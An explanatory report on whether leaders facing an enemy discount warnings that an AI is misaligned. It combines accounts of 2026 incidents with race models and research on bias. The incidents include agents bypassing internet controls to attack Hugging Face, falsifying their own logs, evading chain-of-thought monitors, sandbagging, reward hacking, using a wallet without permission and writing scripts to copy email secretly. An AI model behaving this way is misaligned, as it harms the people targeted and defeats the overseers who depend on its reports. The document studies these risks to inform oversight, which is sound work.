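# How leaders facing an enemy discount warnings that an AI is misaligned

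## What a misalignment warning is and who has to judge it

How leaders under threat judge warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) is a question that concerns both AI safety and the study of international conflict. The leader, a head of government or a military commander, faces an enemy and has access to an AI system whose help could decide the contest. An adviser, perhaps a scientist from the company that built the system, reports evidence that it is untrustworthy. The leader must weigh that evidence, usually without the training to check it, while the enemy prepares its next move.

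Parts of this situation already exist. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a belief that has taken hold in the United States that the country is racing China to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In 2024 a US government commission on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build it, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think the race is dangerous, partly because the winner could lose control of what it had built. They also report doubts about how much the winner would gain. The political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear power could defeat even a superintelligent system's attempts to neutralise its weapons. So nobody has shown that an AI could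 settle a conflict between great powers, but the situation can arise as long as a leader believes that it might.

People also invoke an enemy in peacetime arguments about AI safety. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, complains that technology executives and politicians answer any proposal to slow down by claiming that this would cede ground to China. He calls the claim a con and sits on the board of a political action committee that campaigns for AI guardrails, so he is not neutral. But an adviser who warns about a particular system could plausibly get the same reply.

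*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The French AI safety centre CeSIA uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of alignment as the problem of building machines that "faithfully try to do what we want them to do". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, gives a more practical definition, under which a model is misaligned when it fails to follow instructions, or takes actions that its developer did not authorize and would not have wanted. Christiano's definition concerns a system's aims, while Forlini's concerns its actions, which observers can record. A leader who means to rely on a system in a war needs to know about its aims, because a system with the wrong aims could behave well for months and then stop.

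A *misalignment warning* is a report, test result or incident suggesting that a particular AI system is misaligned. An adviser gives one by reporting, for example, that the system under consideration copied files last week without permission. General warnings about AI don't count, because a leader could accept them fully and still think that system was fine. The researcher Jacob Coxon gave a general warning when he resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. In a statement that Hyams quotes, he said that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out.

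*Decisive help* is AI assistance substantial enough to change who wins a conflict. Finding all of the enemy's missile submarines would probably qualify.

### The forms a warning takes

Many warnings begin as results of behavioural tests, in which a developer gives a model staged tasks and records whether it cheats, deceives or oversteps its permissions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with its flagship model in September, describes many such tests. OpenAI tested whether the model respects warnings, leaves a planted shortcut alone during a difficult hacking problem, misleads users when its search tool is broken, and seeks out other AI agents uninvited. (An agent is a model that carries out a task of many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line.) Outside bodies also ran alignment tests.

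Scores on such tests differ widely between models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured reward hacking, which means earning a good score by an unintended route instead of doing the task. The news site Fakti reported in *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8% across 25 test scenarios, two of Anthropic's Claude models had 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 had 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%.

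A second form of warning casts doubt on the tests themselves. A model shows *evaluation awareness* when its reasoning or conduct indicates that it has recognised a situation as a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. The blogger Zvi, who quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model recognised that its biological knowledge was being tested and underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The results are mixed, and a model that had improved little in biology could produce much the same scores.

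Warnings also come from inside the laboratories. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases*, these included attempts to evade oversight, invented data and files uploaded without the user's consent. By mid-October Forlini had counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page. Most dated from May or June, and the company had found or disclosed them only months later.

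A leader who relies on such reports depends on the laboratory to be candid. California sued OpenAI in November. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that the company discouraged employees from raising safety concerns, and that it admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had made public. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the suit singles out one firm for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. The allegations come from one party to a lawsuit, but a government that depended on a supplier's account of its own system would also have to worry about the supplier's candour.

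### Warnings from 2026

The best-known incident of the year happened in July, when agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

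Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it against real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The third example is a decision that followed a warning. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned update of its flagship, in late September because the model fell short of what the company wanted in "staying within scope and authorization". It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, nearly two months later.

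On 20 October some 40 agents belonging to the research company Trajectory Labs probed the live website of Epoch AI, which maintains a well-known mathematics benchmark, in search of administrators' credentials. Trajectory Labs had asked the agents for the official answers to problems that do not exist and had repeatedly told them never to give up. The Russian-language site AndreyEx, in *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, reports that Trajectory Labs named the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but that Epoch AI could not confirm this independently. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. According to the Hindustan Times in *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI thought the behaviour might stem from training the model to resist malicious instructions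 hidden in its input, but said it was uncertain.

### Why the evidence is ambiguous

A system can fail a test without doing harm. In June an OpenAI research model used a cryptocurrency wallet without permission to pay fees on a test network. Grigera Naón (2026) notes in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that the tokens had little real-world value, and an adviser could fairly call the incident trivial. Another adviser could reply that the sum hardly matters, because the model's chain of thought shows it noticing a limit and finding a reason to cross it. Forlini recounts that the model questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

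The Hugging Face attack can also be read in two ways. OpenAI ran the evaluation with fewer safeguards than its public products have. When its staff later repeated the hacking tasks with the standard ChatGPT setup and instructions, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold. The tasks were also part of the problem, since 93% of those that the agents discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Someone who wanted the system could say that the company had set impossible tasks and removed safeguards. A critic could reply that war also produces impossible tasks, and that an army buying a hacking system might well ask for the safeguards to be removed.

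AISI's case is no clearer. Its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the agents did not break out, and the human maintainer whom one of them targeted rejected its code, as Scientific American reported. AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, leaves uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Yet AISI also called the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The security technologist Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name suggests that the agent grants a wish by means the wisher would have forbidden, which is alarming in a weapon but falls short of betrayal.

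Good results are also open to doubt, because a system can pass a test deceptively. GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest current example. It had the lowest rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's comparison, at 0.8%, but OpenAI reports that it also showed more evaluation awareness than its predecessor. The low rate could mean that it is the best behaved of these models, or that it is unusually good at recognising when it is being tested. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that some behaviours appear only during long tasks, which short tests don't cover, and that future models may learn to omit or hide their reasoning.

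Even the records can be misleading. The agents in the July attack worked on ways to falsify the logs of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found successful small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Somewhat reassuringly, in the reasoning they saw, the agents were always trying to deceive the automated scorer, never human investigators. Forlini reports that in October a model OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

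The people who issue warnings admit most of this. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells customers that a flag from the company's monitoring system does not establish that an agent acted against instructions, and that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, leaves tests designed to provoke misbehaviour out of its list *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies never caught or never reported. An honest adviser can therefore give a leader a probability and some reasons, but very rarely proof, so the leader's judgment can depend partly on hopes and fears.

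### The claim, and the evidence available for it

This report examines whether an enemy's presence makes leaders dismiss evidence that an AI is misaligned. Organisations also ignore warnings when they face no enemy, so examples of ignored warnings are not enough. The claim needs evidence that leaders discount a warning more when they face an enemy than they would have without one. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the resulting security incident on 5 July did not understand what the board was or why it mattered, and they let the evaluations resume. The attack on Hugging Face began within a week. A warning about a military system would have to pass through more people, from researchers to company managers to government advisers to the country's leaders, and some warnings would get lost on the way even in peacetime.

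OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though Bloomberg describes it as in a heated battle with Anthropic for customers. This counts against the idea that competition alone makes people ignore warnings. It is limited evidence about leaders facing an enemy, though, because a commercial rival cannot invade and the delay set OpenAI back about two months. A leader might also believe the warning and accept the AI's help anyway because defeat looked worse than the risk, which would be a choice about risk rather than a misjudgment of the evidence.

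No leader is known to have faced an enemy, an AI's offer of decisive help and a specific warning about that AI all at once. Public reactions to the warnings of 2026 provide some evidence, but most of it has to come from wars and crises in which leaders received warnings about other people or their own plans, and from laboratory experiments on people who were under stress or wanted a particular answer. Neither the historical cases nor the experiments were about AI. The bad news in the historical cases also usually concerned an enemy or a failing campaign, whereas a misalignment warning concerns the AI that offers to save the leader from defeat.

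## Accepting a risk and misjudging it are different things

A leader who knowingly accepts the risk of a suspect AI looks the same from the outside as one who has misread the warning. Working out how much risk an unbiased leader would take helps to tell them apart.

### The acceptance threshold

Suppose the leader can only accept the AI's help or refuse it. Let p be the probability that the AI is misaligned, q the chance of defeat without the AI, and r the chance of defeat with a loyal AI. Let D be the harm from defeat and C the harm from a misaligned AI taking control. Assume that a misaligned AI always takes control if the leader accepts its help and never does if the leader refuses.

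Refusing then has an expected cost of qD. Accepting costs C if the AI is misaligned and rD on average if it is loyal, which gives pC + (1 − p)rD. Accepting is better when this second cost is smaller than qD, and rearranging gives:

p < (q − r)D / (C − rD)

The right-hand side is the *acceptance threshold*, the highest probability of misalignment at which accepting the AI's help still beats refusing it.

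In an example with invented numbers, defeat does 1 unit of harm and AI takeover does 10. In a war that is going badly, the chance of defeat might be 60% without the AI and 10% with a loyal one. The leader should then accept the AI if the probability of misalignment is below 0.5 / 9.9, or about 5%. In peacetime, the chance of a comparable defeat might be 10% without the AI and 5% with a loyal one, which lowers the threshold to 0.05 / 9.95, or about 0.5%. The war makes the acceptable risk ten times higher, even though the leader has misjudged nothing. If an adviser puts the probability of misalignment at 3%, a leader who fully believes the adviser should refuse the AI in peacetime and accept it in the war. The adviser might well think the war had made the leader stop listening.

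The threshold also depends on how bad the leader thinks defeat would be. In the table, the harm from AI takeover stays at 10 and only the harm from defeat changes.

| Cost of defeat | Threshold in war | Threshold in peace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 10 (as bad as AI takeover) | 56% | 5.3% |

A leader who thinks defeat is as bad as AI takeover should accept the AI in wartime even if it is more likely than not to be misaligned. In a strategy paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worry about something similar. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials in an AI race might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control". On the numbers above, officials would tolerate a risk that high if they thought defeat was at least a fifth as bad as takeover.

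Whether this is an error depends on the war. For a people facing extermination, defeat may be about as bad as anything an AI could do. But fear can also make leaders overestimate how bad or how likely defeat would be, which can have the same effect as underestimating the probability of misalignment. Suppose the true chance of defeat without the AI is 30%, but a frightened leader believes it is 60%. The leader should accept at most about a 2% chance of misalignment, but accepts up to 5%. This leader could repeat the adviser's 3% estimate accurately to the cabinet and still make the wrong decision. Better evidence about the AI wouldn't help, because the leader has misjudged the chance of defeat.

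### A test for bias

The stakes should not change a leader's estimate of the probability that an AI is misaligned if the evidence stays the same, because needing an AI badly does not make it more loyal. Suppose a leader would read a set of test results as an 8% chance of misalignment in peacetime but a 3% chance in wartime. That leader is biased, and if the highest risk they would accept in wartime is 5%, the bias leads them to accept an AI they would otherwise reject. A leader who estimates 8% both times, and accepts the AI in wartime because they think defeat would be twice as bad as their advisers assume, does not show this bias, though one can still dispute their view of how bad defeat would be.

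Facing an enemy can justify changing the estimated probability that an AI is misaligned if it changes the evidence. A developer in a hurry may have skipped some tests, and a war may put the system in situations that no test covered. Both are reasons to raise the estimate. If the estimate falls when war breaks out and nobody has run a new test, someone has probably misjudged the risk.

Historical cases rarely allow this test, because it needs two estimates made from the same evidence under different stakes, and the records usually contain one at most. Archives record leaders' decisions more often than the probabilities they had in mind. War also tends to change the evidence and the stakes together. When leaders do mention a probability, they may be trying to reassure colleagues about a decision they have already made.

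According to a footnote in the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), there was a serious fear during the development of the first atomic bomb that setting it off could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Before the test, the builders calculated that the probability was small. They seem to have accepted the risk knowingly, but to rule out bias we would need to know how the same people would have judged the same calculations in a country at peace, and nobody can find that out. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a time when the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war, but that willingness doesn't show how large the people taking the risk thought it was. Experiments on wishful thinking can test for bias where these cases can't, because experimenters can hold the evidence fixed and vary only what people want to be true.

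### How clear-sighted rivals still cut safety

Rivals can also end up with dangerous AI when everyone judges the risk correctly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

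A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. When e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, as the leader in the last row of the table does.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. With n equal teams, the expected loss is ε/n, because the cut adds a chance ε of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If that value is above 1, they take every precaution.

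With two teams and µ = 1, full enmity gives a safety level of 0.5 and so a 50% chance of disaster. At half that enmity, both teams choose total safety and the chance of disaster is zero. If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the formulas give higher chances of disaster, about 67% at full enmity and about 42% at half. This is because the leading team then knows when its rival is close behind, which is when it gains from cutting precautions.

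Each team in this model knows exactly how dangerous its AI is and cuts safety anyway, because it dislikes the thought of the other side winning. Enmity makes a leader at war willing to accept more risk, and it also makes the AI on offer more likely to be misaligned. The leader therefore has reason to take a warning about an AI more seriously if the system was built in a race. The model is very simple, and its exact percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, object that the model leaves out the incentives behind each side's decision to invest.

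### The case for accepting the risk

The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* (March 2026) summarises a Harvard student debate in which one team defended the Trump administration's strategy, including the Pentagon's AI memorandum of January 2026. The team mainly claimed that strategic technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk. It argued that if an AI advantage could decide a contest between great powers, it is too risky to wait for proper legislation, and better to have an imperfect strategy now than to hold out for a perfect one.

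Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose the case for racing but reconstruct it fairly. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is feasible soon, that whoever controls it while rivals don't will be able to dominate them, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that some rival is racing or probably will. If all four assumptions are true, each country does better by racing, whatever its rivals do. Defenders add that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so going slowly would also delay their research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced US policy circles, also argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its AI safe.

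The argument gets stronger if refusing the AI doesn't prevent a takeover. The threshold formula assumes that it does, but an enemy might deploy an equally dangerous system the following week. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) analyses a race in which a misaligned AI ruins both sides, whoever deployed it. The expected loss from ruin is then the same whether a side deploys first or lets its rival do so, and making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change which choice is better. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which deploying has a negative expected value but is still better than coming second. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to wait.

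Tan concludes that even a limited AI disaster would not deter the racers. If he is right, incidents like the attack on Hugging Face would not persuade leaders to stop racing, even if they believed the warning. The probability of misalignment still matters in his model, because a misaligned AI wins its owner nothing. If a warning halves the chance that the AI is aligned, the prize must be twice as large to justify deploying it.

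A leader who thinks the enemy's AI is more dangerous has a further reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Suppose the leader's own AI has a 10% chance of being misaligned, the enemy's has a 20% chance, and AI takeover would be 10 times as bad as defeat. Deploying first then reduces expected harm by 10 × 0.1 = 1, as much as avoiding a certain defeat. In this case, the more a leader fears AI takeover, the stronger the reason to deploy. The argument is valid, but it depends on a comparison that favours the leader's own side, and outsiders can hardly check it because the enemy's test results are presumably secret.

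### Whether racing buys security

The main reply is that winning the race may not make a country safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would let one country dominate another. If AI progress came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A large lead is hard to keep, because rivals can steal the model or sabotage the data centres. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the dominant outcome of the simplest model is mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would bring more growth. A lead is also useless to a government that loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington would have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and that Beijing would have to refrain from a preventive war in the meantime.

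The other reply is that racing makes the rival race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with a payoff table in which only the order of the numbers matters. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side. Racing alone is worth 4 on the racers' view, but the doubts about domination lower it to 3. If both sides race, the payoff falls from 2 to 1 because of the added risk of catastrophe. A country whose rival holds back then gains nothing by racing, and it could lose a good deal by starting a race.

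The level of risk at which leaders do better to hold back depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this point in reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who claims that deterrence can't work for AI unless the chance of doom is well above 50%, because building it and "firing" it are the same act. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, then above a 10% chance of losing control each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. An agreement would be stable once each side could verify that the other was complying. Abraham and colleagues also find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides of AGI outweigh the advantage of being first. Their model assumes that both countries have the same perceptions, but real leaders could differ. In the nine-to-one example, a leader who mistook a 15% risk for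 a 5% one would think racing was better whatever the rival did, and could turn down an agreement that would have held.

A government can also make itself less dependent on the AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States build up its resilience and its ability to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This lowers the chance of defeat without the AI. In the wartime example, cutting that chance from 60% to 30% would lower the acceptable risk of misalignment from 5% to 2%. But a leader who is already losing may not have time for such measures.

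Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what it does. They consider such certainty unrealistic, and they are probably right about rivals at peace. But a government whose enemy is already using advanced AI against it could be nearly certain, and it might accept an AI that may be misaligned for good reasons.

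## Wishes and mental habits as two sources of error

A leader who accepts a suspect AI may have judged the danger correctly. If the leader misjudged it, the error can have two sources. A *motivated bias* is an error people make because they want or need a conclusion to be true. A *cognitive bias*, which some scholars call an unmotivated bias, comes from ordinary mental shortcuts, regardless of what they want.

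Suppose an adviser reports that a military AI copied its own files to an outside server during a test and left this out of its log. One leader is losing the war and sees no way to avoid defeat without the AI. She asks whether the test was realistic and whether the adviser has a grudge against the supplier, though she would never have asked this about a clean result. Her bias is motivated, because she wants the warning to be wrong. Another leader has used the system for a year to plan supply routes, with few problems. He is used to thinking of it as a machine, so he assumes the copying was a malfunction. This bias is cognitive. It comes from habit, and he would think the same if the war had ended a month ago.

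If the enemy disappeared, a leader with a motivated bias would no longer need the AI and could listen to the warning, but a leader with a cognitive bias would still misread it. Motivated bias should therefore directly make leaders listen less when they are under threat, while cognitive bias should make them listen badly in general. In early 2022, for example, several European governments doubted American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine, though they were not at war themselves. War could still make a cognitive bias worse indirectly, for instance by giving the leader more months of good service from the AI to remember.

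Motives can also lead people to believe a warning too easily. An air force general who has spent a career arguing for crewed aircraft, for example, might be delighted to hear that the AI is untrustworthy.

### Leaders who need their policy to work

The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein developed the motivated explanation while studying why deterrence fails. Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing would-be attackers that it would do them more harm than good. Lebow and Stein found that many attackers acted because they faced a danger at home or abroad that they thought only a successful challenge could remove. Classical theory assumes instead that states attack when they see an opportunity. Leaders who believe they must act tend to convince themselves that the action will work, and then discount warnings that it will end in disaster. They expect the enemy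 to back down because they know they can't do so themselves.

Part of the evidence comes from Lebow's study of brinkmanship crises, in which one state challenges another's commitment and expects the other state to back down rather than fight. The challenger usually had no good evidence for this expectation, and in most cases the evidence contradicted it. Most of the challenges went badly, forcing the challenger to retreat or go to war.

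Stein's work on Egypt provides a more detailed example. Israel had taken the Sinai peninsula in 1967, and by 1969 Egypt could neither accept the loss nor sustain the military effort needed to recapture it. Its leaders chose a limited war of attrition, which was supposed to end with their army crossing the Suez Canal. The plan relied on inflicting many casualties on Israel, yet it assumed that Israel would not escalate for fear of casualties. Israel instead bombed targets deep inside Egypt. Stein and Lebow attribute the contradiction in the plan to the leaders' lack of a good option, which led them to persuade themselves that a bad one would succeed.

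In 1973 Egypt went to war again, but this time its leaders had not misjudged Israel's resolve. Desperate leaders can evidently take great risks whether or not they are deceiving themselves.

Lebow and Stein worked mainly with ten cases in which deterrence failed, because failures produce crises, inquiries and memoirs that scholars can study. They acknowledge that relying on failures makes their explanations tentative, since leaders may have been just as desperate in cases where deterrence worked. For the same reason, we can't learn from their cases how often desperate leaders heeded warnings.

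### Errors that need no wish

Robert Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, gives more attention to errors that people would make even if they had no stake in the answer. He cites a basic finding of cognitive psychology, that people's images of others change slowly and persist despite contradictory information. He also observes that statesmen generally think their intentions are clear, especially when they have no plans to expand, so they seldom try to see their actions as an adversary would.

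According to Jervis, many Japanese leaders before Pearl Harbor expected the United States to fight a limited war and then accept a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. American leaders did little to correct this belief, because they knew their own outlook so well that they assumed others knew it too. The American mistake looks cognitive, since they had nothing to gain from being misunderstood. The Japanese mistake could be either cognitive or wishful, because a government that had decided on war with a stronger country would have found it very convenient to believe that the Americans would tire of fighting.

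The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo asked in 2013 which evidence leaders use to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. According to one rationalist theory, they should look at costly actions, such as withdrawing from a foreign war, because a hostile state would be reluctant to fake them. According to another, they should look at changes in the adversary's armed forces. Yarhi-Milo's *selective attention thesis* is that leaders favour evidence that fits their existing expectations and theories, or that is vivid, like the impression someone made at a personal meeting. They neglect abstract, colourless evidence, even if it is very reliable. Intelligence organisations, by contrast, tend to infer an adversary's intentions from its weapons, because they put most of their effort into tracking weapons.

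Yarhi-Milo compared the three theories using interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Her cases were British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. Selective attention fitted these cases better than the other two theories did. However, she did not examine whether anyone had judged the adversary correctly, so her findings show what leaders notice but not how often it misleads them.

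A strong prior opinion is not in itself a bias. Two people who start from different beliefs can both reason correctly about the same evidence and still disagree. Yarhi-Milo expects some leaders to do worse and not revise their beliefs at all when they receive strong evidence. She also says leaders' needs help shape their interpretations, so her thesis allows for motivated bias as well as mental habit.

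### Testing the two explanations in the archives

In 1994 the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann published a method for testing psychological explanations of political decisions with archival records instead of laboratory experiments. According to Leung's *An Evaluation of the Prescriptive Utility of Psychological Bias Theory* (2005), Kaufmann applied such explanations to a single case so that other researchers could use his study as a model.

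A single case can help separate motivated from cognitive bias because the two would leave different patterns in the documents. If the bias is motivated, the officials with the most to lose should be the most dismissive, and their estimates of the danger should fall as they become more committed to the policy, even without new evidence. If it is cognitive, the estimates should depend on what each official already believed and how vivid the evidence was, and officials with nothing at stake should make the same mistake.

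The American failure to foresee China's entry into the Korean War is a good test case. In September 1950, United Nations forces under General Douglas MacArthur landed at Inchon and broke the North Korean army, which had nearly driven them off the peninsula. The Truman administration decided to cross the 38th parallel, the pre-war border, and unite the country. On 3 October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. Officials in Washington mostly thought he was bluffing, and the troops crossed within a week.

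MacArthur met President Truman on Wake Island on 15 October and assured him that China would not intervene, and that if it did, it would send so few troops that he could easily defeat them. Chinese divisions began crossing the Yalu River into Korea four days later. They attacked in late October, badly damaged an American regiment at Unsan, and then withdrew into the mountains. On 24 November MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to end the war. The Chinese counterattacked almost at once with a force far larger than he had thought possible, and thousands of UN soldiers died in the retreat.

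Charles Vandepeer's *Self-Deception and the 'Conspiracy of Optimism'* (2019) treats this as a motivated error. MacArthur and his intelligence chief had multiple warnings and evidence of Chinese troops in North Korea, and they disregarded what did not fit MacArthur's preferred view. Vandepeer, a former Australian intelligence officer, defines self-deception as "can see but won't", a phrase he takes from the deception scholar Barton Whaley. But the possible motives he lists range from hubris to reluctance to make the effort of changing one's mind, and that reluctance is close to what Jervis would call an ordinary habit of thought.

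A cognitive explanation fits Washington's mistake well. Many officials reasoned that China had missed its best chance in the summer, when UN forces held only a corner of the peninsula, and that a new and poor government would not choose to fight the United States. They also thought Beijing could see that America had no designs on Chinese territory, which is the overconfidence about one's own intentions that Jervis describes. In October the Central Intelligence Agency judged full-scale intervention possible but unlikely that year. Its analysts had less need than MacArthur for a quick victory, yet they made much the same mistake.

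MacArthur's conduct in November is harder to explain without a motive. Early in the month he wanted permission to bomb the bridges over the Yalu, and he told Washington that the troops pouring across them threatened to destroy his command. Within days he was again confident of complete victory and was planning his offensive. His estimate of the danger fell when his aim changed from getting the bombing approved to launching an attack. The Chinese had broken contact, which gave him some reason to be less worried. He may also have knowingly exaggerated the danger to get permission. Shared assumptions therefore seem to have been enough to mislead Washington in October, and MacArthur's wishes probably contributed to the error in November.

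Leung, who chose the decision to cross the 38th parallel as one of his two test cases, concludes that knowing about such biases could help policymakers decide better. It could not guarantee success, he adds, because information may be missing and the opponent may misperceive things too. Korea is also an imperfect comparison for a warning about an AI, because the Americans were winning when they made their mistake and did not need to cross the parallel to avoid defeat.

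### Experiments with feared outcomes

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues ran five experiments with 1,714 participants to test whether fear of an outcome changes what people see. In the first, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. In some blocks, a left tilt carried a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within about eight seconds, and in others a right tilt did.

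Their answers had no effect on the shock, and they could earn money by being accurate, so they did best by reporting what they saw. But they recognised dangerous patterns less often than safe ones. This is *wishful thinking*, judging a feared outcome less likely because one fears it. Three online experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and had the same result. The gap in accuracy was about 4 percentage points in the shock experiment and one of the online ones, and about 8 and 17 points in the other two. Across all 1,114 participants in the four experiments, average accuracy was 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for dangerous ones. Guessing would give 50%, so accuracy above chance was almost a third lower for dangerous patterns.

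Engelmann and colleagues checked two other explanations. Some participants might have thought that their answers controlled the losses, but the gap was still 8.3 points among the 81% who correctly said they did not. Fear might also have made people careless, but their average accuracy was barely lower than in rounds where they could lose nothing.

Ambiguity made the bias stronger in all four experiments. Someone who clearly sees a left tilt can hardly believe anything else. With shocks, the gap was about 2 points for the easiest patterns and about 8 for the hardest, and only the latter was statistically significant.

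Larger rewards for accuracy did not reliably reduce wishful thinking. When the researchers raised the bonus by as much as 200 times, participants took longer to answer and said they concentrated more, but in the first three experiments they became neither more accurate nor less biased. In the fourth, they had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, so they could get the right answer by counting. Among those who sometimes counted, a higher bonus reduced wishful thinking. The 36 people who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias. Caring more about the truth apparently reduces bias only if the extra effort produces better evidence.

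The bias also did not clearly grow with the size of the threat. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from 10 pence to £5, participants reported more anxiety, but the increase in wishful thinking was small and not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that a more dangerous enemy makes a leader more biased, although a £5 loss is a very weak stand-in for losing a war.

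The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. One group of 300 people started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever a certain pattern appeared. Another 300 started with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever the good pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8, so the main difference was the framing. The loss group showed wishful thinking of about 14 points. The gain group showed none, and was about 5 points more accurate when the pattern brought no gain. The researchers suggest that some people in the gain group were hedging, because the accuracy bonus would console them if they missed the gain.

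If this holds for leaders, those who see an AI as a rescue from defeat should be more biased than those who see it as a way to win more. The finding may also explain why earlier experiments, most of which used gains, gave mixed results. A 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl, which Engelmann and colleagues cite, found that people's wishes affected their predictions of outcomes but not the probabilities they stated.

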